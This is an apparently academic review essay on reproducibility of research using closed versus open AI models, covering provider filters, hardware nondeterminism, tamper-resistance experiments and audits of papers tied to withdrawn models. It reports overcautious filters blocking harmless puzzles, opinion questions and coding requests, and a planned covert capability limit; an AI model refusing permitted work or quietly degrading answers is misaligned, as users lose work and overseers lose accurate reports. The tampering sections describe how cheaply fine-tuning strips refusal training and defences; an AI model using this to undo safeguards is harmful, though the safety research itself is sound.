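Chen and colleagues also put 100 sensitive questions to GPT-4. It answered 21 directly in March and 5 in June, and they guessed that the number fell because OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer. Over the same months, the share of 1,506 opinion-poll questions that it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. A social scientist using GPT-4 to study political opinions would have lost most of the data, perhaps because of a change meant to prevent harm. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the refusal training or a filter around the model.

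Filters have since become a larger part of the product. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a few approved organisations, with safeguards lifted in some areas, and Fable 5 went to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 and send those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

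Tests of scientific knowledge triggered the classifiers far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two scores for Fable 5 from the testing firm Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a wrong answer. Neither score measures Fable 5, because the higher one mixes two models and the lower one mostly reflects the filter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to do its verified evaluation because Anthropic keeps every request for 30 days to look for misuse, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

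The filters can also block material unrelated to any danger. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on logic puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. A filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of the 600 puzzles. On the 14 it answered, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1, but its overall score was 0.02, the lowest of all. Fourteen puzzles are too few to show how good the model is, especially since they were only the ones that got past the filter. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in formal notation but accepted some of those in prose, so a test's wording can determine which models appear to fail. Eisner treats such scores as lower bounds, which would be sensible for other benchmarks too.

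Fable 5's filters also changed while its name stayed the same. After a suspension in June, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges. In August the company retrained the biology classifier, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. By then the fallback model was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. According to an Anthropic support page, the update reached the company's own apps and platform first and was to reach Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later. For a while, two laboratories with different cloud suppliers could put the same biology question to "Claude Fable 5" and get answers from different models.

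Anthropic told users about these fallbacks, but its original plan also included safeguards that users would not see. Willison (2026) quotes the plan from Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document describing the model's testing and safety measures. When users asked for help developing the most advanced language models, Anthropic would quietly make Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the prompt. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected strongly, and that within a day of the launch the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Under the original plan, anyone measuring how well Fable 5 could design such models would have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

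Preventing misuse can therefore conflict with reproducible research even when nobody releases any weights. A provider has good reason to update a filter as soon as attackers find a way past it, and to keep the details from them, but both make old results harder to repeat or interpret. Some restrictions on information are themselves safeguards. For example, *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists attempts to extract Fable 5's summarised reasoning among blocked requests.

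How much a provider's filters affect a study depends on its subject. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, counted blocked and empty replies from closed models and found them in well under 1% of samples, too few to affect the results. Studies of biology, cybersecurity and AI development are at much greater risk. Providers could reduce the damage by dating each version of a filter and labeling every answer with the model that produced it, which would reveal little to attackers.

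### Why the same weights can give different answers

Running the model oneself removes the hidden filters, but the answers can still vary. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open-weight models on the same questions under 12 combinations of graphics processor type, number of processors and batch size, which is how many requests the machine handles together. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token and so, in theory, gives the same answer every time.

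Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Many models use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 rounds the result up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each addition rounds back down to 1. The hardware and the batch size affect the order in which a processor adds numbers, so they also affect the rounding.

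Such differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but on another "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, everything after it can differ too. Models that write long chains of reasoning have more chances to diverge.

The worst case was a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, whose accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. The competition has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics questions, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Small differences between models on short tests may therefore come from the setup, while large differences on long tests should remain when the hardware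 changes.

Researchers who have the weights can reduce this variation. When Yuan and colleagues switched to the more precise 32-bit format, the variation on AIME disappeared for that model and nearly disappeared elsewhere. This format takes more memory, so they also built a method that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Other engineers have made results independent of batch size on one type of processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a system designed to give bit-for-bit identical results on different types of processor. Users of a closed model must accept the hardware, precision and batch size the provider chooses.

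Exact repetition isn't always necessary. Yuan and colleagues recommend running a test many times with some randomness and reporting the average and its spread. A similar check helps separate noise from real change in a closed model. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Between March and June, 27% of answers changed, far more than run-to-run variation would explain.

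### When a closed model is enough

Some research questions are about the product itself. A psychologist who wants to know how ChatGPT affects its users should study ChatGPT, including its filters and hidden instructions, because that is what those users encounter. Studying an open model would answer a different question. Research on harm is similar, since one documented case of a chatbot giving dangerous advice matters even if nobody can reproduce it.

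A closed model is also enough when the result can be checked without it. Michaelov and colleagues cite an inequality in geometry that a mathematician discovered and proved with the help of AI. Others can check the proof line by line even if the model is no longer available. Similarly, showing that an AI system can do a task requires only a reliable record that one did it once.

The strongest objection to avoiding closed models is that they perform better. In Eisner's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 80% of the puzzles, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, completed 53%. None of the 25 models tested was fully open. Researchers who want to know what AI can do at its best, or which dangers are closest, cannot rely on weaker models. Michaelov and colleagues reply that a high reported score is not a sufficient reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders cannot verify what produced it. That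 is a fair objection to claims that one model is better than another, but a weaker one to claims that some available system can do the task.

McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, recommend that psychologists prioritise open models and standardise how they report using any model. A separate group has since published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). Michaelov and colleagues would go further and let reviewers reject papers that draw general conclusions from closed models without dealing with the three problems.

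Open models seem like the right default, provided researchers can use closed ones when they state a reason. Cost is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because several companies offer cheap access to open-weight models, and the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used ones. A team that needs a closed model can often run the same experiment on an open one too. If the effect appears in both, others can still study it after the provider retires the closed model.

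## Experiments on safeguards built into the weights

Researchers depend on developers to release open models, and developers have more reason to release them if some protection against misuse remains after download. To find out how much remains, researchers download a model, try to undo its safeguards and measure what the altered model will do. Most of these experiments use open-weight models, but the results also apply to fully open ones because the tests required only the weights.

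### Refusal training

Refusal training does badly in these tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The team, which included researchers from the University of Waterloo in Canada and the research group FAR.AI, scored each model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score meant that the model complied with a specific and convincing answer.

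The team also tested each model's general knowledge before and after tampering, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score. This condition excludes attacks that damage a model so badly that it would not be much use to a criminal. In one run without the condition, the testers made Qwen3-8B as compliant as they could, but its accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

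Even with the condition, at least one attack pushed every model's harm score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some had little protection to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before any tampering. Two of the nine kinds of tampering were harmless fine-tuning that a business might do, and these also weakened refusals, though far less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

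None of the 21 models had more than 8 billion weights, and five were experimental versions of a single Llama model, although a University of Waterloo news release, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models. Larger models seem no safer. In a shorter set of tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.93.

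Larger models are also more dangerous once their refusals are gone, because they know more. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights. They multiplied each model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it answered. They define the safety gap as the difference in this product before and after tampering.

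Most of the intact Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, so the product of their answer rate and their accuracy on biology questions stayed below 0.05 whatever their size. After tampering, some models answered as many as 95% of the requests. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, so if both answered 95% of requests, their products would be 0.52 and 0.81. The gap between the intact and tampered models' products widened with size in both families.

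Tampering hardly changed the models' accuracy, so refusal training had hidden their knowledge without removing it. A developer who tested only the intact models would have found roughly the same low risk at every model size. Few developers report testing tampered versions, though OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

### Tamper-resistant training

Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo by changing how they train the finished model. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make hostile fine-tuning, which is further training intended to bring out harmful behaviour, either fail or ruin the model. Some methods simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until the simulated attacks fail. Others, such as circuit breaking, scramble the model's internal processing whenever a harmful topic comes up. Many unlearning methods have the same aim.

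Enough fine-tuning will undo any of these safeguards, so researchers measure how much it takes. They usually count in steps, each a single adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. Papers that introduce a new defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other groups tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

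The two figures are in different units, so they differ less than they appear to. With 16 examples in a batch, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples, so some of the developers' claims may be roughly right. But the defences would still not be strong, because Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Some defences are much weaker. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, describe research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

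Hossain and colleagues applied each of seven defences to three models and ran the same attacks on all of them. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD made almost no difference on two of the models, where average harm scores stayed within 0.04 of the undefended versions' scores. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is no better than guessing, yet the attacks still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70. A model with so little knowledge poses little danger even with a high harm score, but nobody would want to release it.

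TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, performed best of the seven. It lowered the average harm score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. Hossain and colleagues also tested a version of the same Llama model that TAR's developers had published. Its worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its knowledge score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18, partly because it no longer followed the required answer format.

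Some defences work against a weak attack. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings, the harm score of Qwen3-8B after a deliberately limited attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, because the company can limit how much training they do. People who download a model can train it as much as they like, and the tuned defences still failed against the full-strength attack.

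Researchers do not fully understand why these methods fail. The most likely explanation is that developers apply them after the model has already learned the dangerous material, when a relatively small adjustment to the weights only makes that material harder to reach. Data filtering avoids this problem by removing the material before training starts.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of filtering a language model's training data. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, examined whether a model that had never read about a dangerous subject would be harder to adapt for misuse. For safety, they used fairly harmless biology related to biological threats as a stand-in for dangerous material.

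They built and tested the filter as follows.

1. A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject.
2. A program searched the training collection for these terms. It approved any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the collection, and flagged the rest.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read flagged documents and approved those that only happened to use the same words.
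4. The team trained new models from scratch on the approved text, and one more on the unfiltered text for comparison.

The team used step 3 only in the milder of its two filters, and only for the last phase of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The stricter filter removed everything that step 2 had flagged. In the main phase, both filters removed everything flagged in step 2, which was 8.42% of documents. Most of these must have been harmless, since the team chose to remove too much rather than too little. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training needed.

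Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some of their text more than once to reach the same total. On tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right on the standard multiple-choice test of the filtered subject, so the test can overstate what a model knows. This makes the 55% that Dombrowski and colleagues recorded for their smallest Llama model on the same test much less impressive. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

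The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after training. The table compares filtering with circuit breaking, the strongest of those methods in earlier tests.

| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
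|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions on the subject | Knows much less | Knows much less |
| Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text | Still works | Soon fails |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Lasts up to 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Works |
| Hostile fine-tuning, with the answer supplied | Fails | Fails |

For the last two rows, the team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but only until the team fine-tuned it. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a summary in the prompt together.

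This failure matters more now that models routinely search the web. A filtered model connected to a search engine can look up much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model probably adds little. That seems right for facts stated in a single paper, like those in their questions, which were written to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. It is less convincing for tasks that require finding dozens of papers and judging which to trust. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether the same is true of large models.

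### The price of undoing a filter

Fine-tuning for ten thousand steps is not expensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated from the running times in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* that one hostile fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in rented computing power. O'Brien and colleagues also note that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

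They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding the right text. The project that produced their documents spent over $200,000 on its text collections and tests, and they suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect. However, they admit that nobody has studied how much effort such a collection takes or how good it has to be.

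If they are right, filtering protects a model mainly by making an attacker find and select the missing material. Refusal training offers no such protection, because the knowledge is already in the weights. The benefit of filtering is large where the key texts on a subject are obscure or secret, and small where anyone can download them from a public database.

### Larger models and finer filters

The 2026 follow-ups on language models have not used larger models than *Deep Ignorance* did. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their best method hid individual medical words and phrases but kept the surrounding text. It removed as much medical knowledge as a filter that discards whole documents, while preserving more knowledge of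 related biology.

The effect grew with the size of the model. The largest model trained with medical words removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. Both kinds of filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. Rathi and Radford also tested filtering alongside another safeguard, training the models to refuse medical questions. The word-filtered model refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model was poor at telling medical questions from other requests and often refused harmless ones too.

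Their tampering results are less favorable to document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as much text after word-level filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* found an advantage of more than ten times for document filtering. The studies differ in unlearning method, subject and measure of recovery, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Until someone tests both filters on the same large model, the tenfold figure is best treated as the result of one experiment.

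Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a language model with more than 6.9 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. In smaller models, filtering removes more ability as the models grow, which is encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion weights. But larger models may also learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an unanswered question, along with how well filters work on other languages and on images.

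The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filtering as more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, trained without toxic and other harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They suspect that helping with a weapon requires precise facts found in relatively few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost any text. Filtering therefore cannot do much about scams or harassment. In cybersecurity, it might do as much harm as good, because much of the text that teaches a model to attack software also teaches it to defend software.

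### Filtering in a fully open model

In some ways, filtering fits fully open models unusually well. Unlike unlearning, it protects every checkpoint, and it does not interfere with reproducibility. The main drawback is that researchers in the filtered field, such as virologists who need a model that understands viruses, would have to use a different one.

Publishing the data also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mention filtering, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. More recent documentation can give just as little detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. An outsider with the training data could search for dangerous documents that the filter missed,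 check other languages, or count the harmless papers it removed.

The same openness lets others work out what the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. This probably protects less than it seems to, because most of their training text came from DCLM, a public collection. An attacker could run the published filter on that collection to find the removed documents, so withholding them mostly just causes delay.

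A broad filter reveals less about which documents are dangerous than a narrow one. If a developer removes 8% of a collection and most of that is ordinary biology, the removed documents are a poor guide to the dangerous ones. A precise filter that removed only the worst 0.01% would preserve far more useful science, but its list of removals would help an attacker much more. Developers of closed models can filter precisely without this worry. The developer of a fully open model must choose between losing harmless material, revealing the dangerous material and keeping part of the filter secret.

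For the most dangerous subjects, keeping part of the filtering process secret is a reasonable compromise. A developer could publish the filtered data and a general description of the method, and let a few trusted reviewers examine the removed documents. Strictly speaking, the release would not be fully open, because outsiders could not rebuild the data from its original sources. They could still inspect all the training data and repeat the training, which is what most research needs.

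The cleanest way to measure a filter's effect is to train a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, as *Deep Ignorance* did. The team could safely publish both because the models were weak, and it had stopped training them once they reached about 50% on the standard test of the subject. With a highly capable model, the unfiltered version would be the model that the filter was supposed to prevent, so developers may have to run such comparisons on small models and estimate the effect on large ones.

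### The viruses left out of Evo 2

The genome model Evo 2 is an example of filtering in a real release. It resembles a language model but predicts the letters of DNA instead of words, and biologists use it to study and design genetic sequences. Its developers, led by the Arc Institute in California, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of living things that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. They published the data and code along with the weights, so anyone can confirm the omission.

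*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that brief further training could undermine the exclusion. The researchers further trained the version with 7 billion weights and tested it on a virus left out of both the original and the further training. Within 50 steps, or about 45 minutes on one processor, the model predicted the virus's genome as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had originally trained on. Excluding individual species therefore offers little protection if data on close relatives remains available.

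Predicting a genome falls far short of designing a working virus, so this result does not establish how dangerous the altered model was. Maiwald and colleagues report that a separate team found further training improved some of Evo 2's more worrying abilities. But no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody can tell how much ability the exclusion removed or whether the further training restored all of it.

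Maiwald and colleagues filled this gap for models of proteins, the molecules that genes encode. Such models learn patterns in proteins much as Evo 2 learns patterns in DNA. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some on a full collection of proteins and some on collections without viral proteins. In one test, each model predicted how mutations would affect a protein. From the smallest models to the largest, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

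It was also cheap to undo. Even for the largest model, further training on viral proteins restored the lost ability to predict their sequences for an estimated $47 to $79, compared with roughly $15 for a model about a fifth of that size. The cost therefore rises with size, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that it might become a real obstacle for much larger models, though they tested none near that size. The estimates exclude the work of finding suitable data, but protein data is mostly public.

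One finding supports controls on data. The protein models learned little about one family of viruses from data on other families, so an attacker could not easily make up for a missing family. Knowledge did carry over in the Evo 2 test, but that test involved much closer relatives. Restricting access to data on whole families might therefore work where restrictions on single species would not. AI developers cannot do this alone, because the sequences are in public databases that biologists use every day.

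Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models, the filtered or withheld data, or the fine-tuning code, because these could help someone undo a filter. They describe their methods in enough detail that a well-funded group could repeat the work, but nobody can download the models to check the results. Research on making open models safe can thus involve the same conflict between safety and reproducibility as releasing the models.

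### From test results to real attackers

Unlike typical criminals, the people running these experiments had powerful processors, experience in training models and, in most cases, a suitable collection of text ready to use. Hossain and colleagues ran each attack 40 times with different settings and kept the most harmful result that met their condition. A novice working alone would probably do worse. But a skilled attacker might find a method that the testers had not thought of, so O'Brien and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what is possible.

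The average attacker's skill may not matter much, because only one person has to succeed. Anyone who removes a model's safeguards can put the altered copy online, and others can then use it without doing any training themselves. A single payment of $50 or $80 might therefore serve thousands of people. Raising the cost to $50,000 would still deter individuals more than governments or organised groups.

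None of the experiments measured harm itself. Hossain and colleagues used an automatic judge to rate how specific and convincing a reply was, but convincing instructions may not work. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts, but an attack also requires equipment, practice and the ability to recover from mistakes. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links scores to biological risk. A large rise in a harm score could therefore mean a large increase in danger or almost none.

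The experiments also compare a model with an altered version of itself, so they do not measure marginal risk. Even a filter that nobody could undo would achieve little in the next Olmo if attackers could still download a stronger open-weight model without one. It would start to matter if other developers adopted similar filters. Filtering may matter sooner for specialised scientific models such as Evo 2, which have fewer substitutes than chatbots.

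## Attempts to repeat published studies and audits of the literature

Safeguards built into the weights give only partial protection, so the case for publishing models depends a good deal on how much this benefits research. If other teams could usually repeat studies done with closed models, the benefit would be small. Researchers have checked whether such studies can be repeated by rerunning old experiments and by counting the papers that rely on models since withdrawn. Both approaches have revealed serious problems, though closed models cause fewer of them than the headline figures suggest.

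### Running old experiments again

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat studies that relied on OpenAI's models. They started with 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. They took the 78 papers that experimented with language models from one conference and seven papers from the other, each of which had a badge showing that reviewers had approved the paper's code and data.

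| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Experimented with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Seemed to come with complete code and data | 18 |
| Ran successfully | 5 |
| Gave partly the same results | 2 |
| Gave fully the same results | 0 |

The team ran each of the five working experiments up to 30 times, or until the cost approached $500, and sometimes repeated only part of a study. They used these runs to estimate a 95% range for each result, and counted an original figure as reproduced if it fell within that range. The next table gives one example from each study.

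| Task | Original result | Range in the reruns | Study as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs into other languages | 79.9% correct | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
| Summarising PHP code | Score of 19.99 | 16.6–17.0 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns from a description | Score of 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | 75.2% of warnings correct | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
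| Sorting the messages in software logs | Score of 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Partly reproduced |

The gap was largest for code translation. The reruns agreed fairly closely, so chance cannot explain the gap. The original paper identified the model only as "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues chose the June 2023 snapshot. They also had to build the software environment for running the translated programs because the original team had not supplied a complete one. Either difference could have lowered the score, and the reruns cannot separate their effects.

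The code summary study is more worrying because the reruns changed its practical advice. It had tested a way of improving prompts by adding information about the code. In the reruns, prompts with this information still did slightly better than ordinary ones for Java, but they did worse for Python and PHP. Most of the original experiments had used a model that OpenAI no longer offered, so Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably in a newer version.

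Even the partial successes should be interpreted with some care. In the study of security flaws, the share of correct warnings under one setup ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so many different original figures would have counted as reproduced. The log study was much steadier, with 25 of its 32 results falling inside the range and the others close to it.

Most attempts to repeat the 85 papers failed before anyone could compare results. Thirty-five papers came with no code or data, and another 15 came with materials too incomplete to recover. Eight did not specify the model, referring only to "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

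Of the 18 studies that looked complete, six turned out to lack scripts or other parts, six did not specify which versions of supporting software they needed, and five had faulty code. Five relied on models that OpenAI had withdrawn, though two of those still ran in part. The other three each had a second recorded problem, such as faulty code or an outdated connection to an outside service, so open weights alone would have fixed very few of the 13 studies that did not run.

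However, a withdrawn model was the only obstacle the team could do nothing about. They could track down old software versions, and in one case they rebuilt a missing evaluation program from its description. Replicators therefore sometimes have to finish their experiments before a model is withdrawn. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) ran all its experiments on a 2024 snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic's withdrawal date, so that it could use the same model as the original study.

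### Drift over 18 months

Results can also change while a model is still available. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly gave four GPT models the same test over the 18 months to December 2025. The models had to predict a material's bandgap from its chemical formula. The bandgap is the energy, measured in electronvolts (eV), needed to free an electron so that the material can conduct electricity.

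| Model | Average error over the period | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues traced the 43% to a single change on November 20, 2024. They call the change undocumented, but OpenAI's list of model versions includes a GPT-4o snapshot with that date. The model name they used may have started pointing to the new snapshot. If so, requesting an older snapshot by its full name would have avoided the jump.

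The smaller figures are harder to interpret. Venugopal and colleagues removed some of the randomness by asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer. But they did not track an open-weight model over the same period for comparison, so it is unclear how much of a 9% or 13% deviation came from changes at OpenAI.

### Counting papers that depend on withdrawn models

Rerunning studies is slow and expensive, so other researchers have looked at the models named in large numbers of papers. They distinguish deprecation, when a provider announces that it will withdraw a model, from shutdown, when the model stops working.

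In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), the largest of these audits, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues collected 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 to list the models that the researchers in each paper had run, leaving out those they only cited. Dong and colleagues checked 100 papers by hand and found that about 95% of the listed models were correct. They then compared the models with the withdrawal dates published by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows the results as of June 2026.

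| Papers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used a closed model from one of the three companies | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one of these models deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All of them shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

About four in five of the papers that had lost a model also used at least one other closed model with no recorded shutdown (last row). If a paper compared five models and one is gone, other researchers can still check much of it. The audit did not record how important each model was to a study, so the missing one may sometimes have been essential.

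Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. When a paper said just "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the dates for that family of models. This method is rough because snapshots in the same family can have different shutdown dates. OpenAI scheduled the shutdowns of the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 seven months apart. More than a quarter of mentions were too vague to match to any dated release, and the audit did not count those models as withdrawn. Dong and colleagues therefore regard their figures as minimums.

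The figures are also out of date. GPT-4, which 6,513 of the papers used, was due to shut down completely on October 23, 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns. GPT-4o, which 6,502 used, is due to shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so a few well-funded groups might keep access longer.

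Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) did a similar audit of PubMed, a database of biomedical research, in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. They searched abstracts rather than full papers, ignored vague names such as "ChatGPT" and kept the 50 most common models. This left 8,931 mentions of a model in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of mentions, the provider had withdrawn the model before the paper came out or was due to withdraw it within two years afterwards. Only 2.9% of mentions were of models already withdrawn at publication.

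The 41.6% is a share of all mentions, including those of open-weight models, which have no shutdown date. Among closed models with a traceable version, the share was about 54%. It would now be higher, because OpenAI had not yet announced the end of GPT-4o when Wolfrath and colleagues collected shutdown dates, so none of that model's 1,318 mentions counted towards the total.

Slow publishing makes the problem worse. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 months after its release, and a third of the 172 biomedical papers that used it came out after that, so their readers could never repeat the work on the same model.

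### How long scientists keep using a model

Researchers also stop using models over time, even if no one withdraws them. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them. A language model classified each citation by whether the researchers had used the cited model in their methods or only mentioned it. The study defined a model's lifespan as the time during which its yearly use stays above half of its peak.

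With each later year of release, models took 27% less time to reach peak use and had a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, if models released in one year typically last four years, those released three years later would last about 4 × 0.77³ = 1.8 years. Recent models have been observed for less time, which could exaggerate the trend, but it remained strong when Trišović required a longer observation period.

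A model's year of release predicted its lifespan much better than its size, design or openness did. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't seem to keep scientists interested in a model for longer. But it does let people run the model to check old results after others have stopped using it.

Two of these audits will become harder to repeat. Wolfrath and colleagues used a GPT-4o snapshot to extract the model names, and Trišović used GPT-4.1 mini to classify citations. OpenAI plans to shut both down on January 14, although Wolfrath and colleagues used GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service, which may follow a different schedule. Dong and colleagues published their prompts and the exact version of Gemma 4 they used, so anyone with suitable hardware can rerun their extraction.

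### Which problems open weights would solve

Studies can be impossible to repeat for several reasons besides a withdrawn model. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and any accompanying code and data. They found problems with access or legal terms in 35.9% of papers, missing or unusable code in 35.5% and missing version information in 32.2%. Only 13.3% had no problems in any of the review's seven categories.

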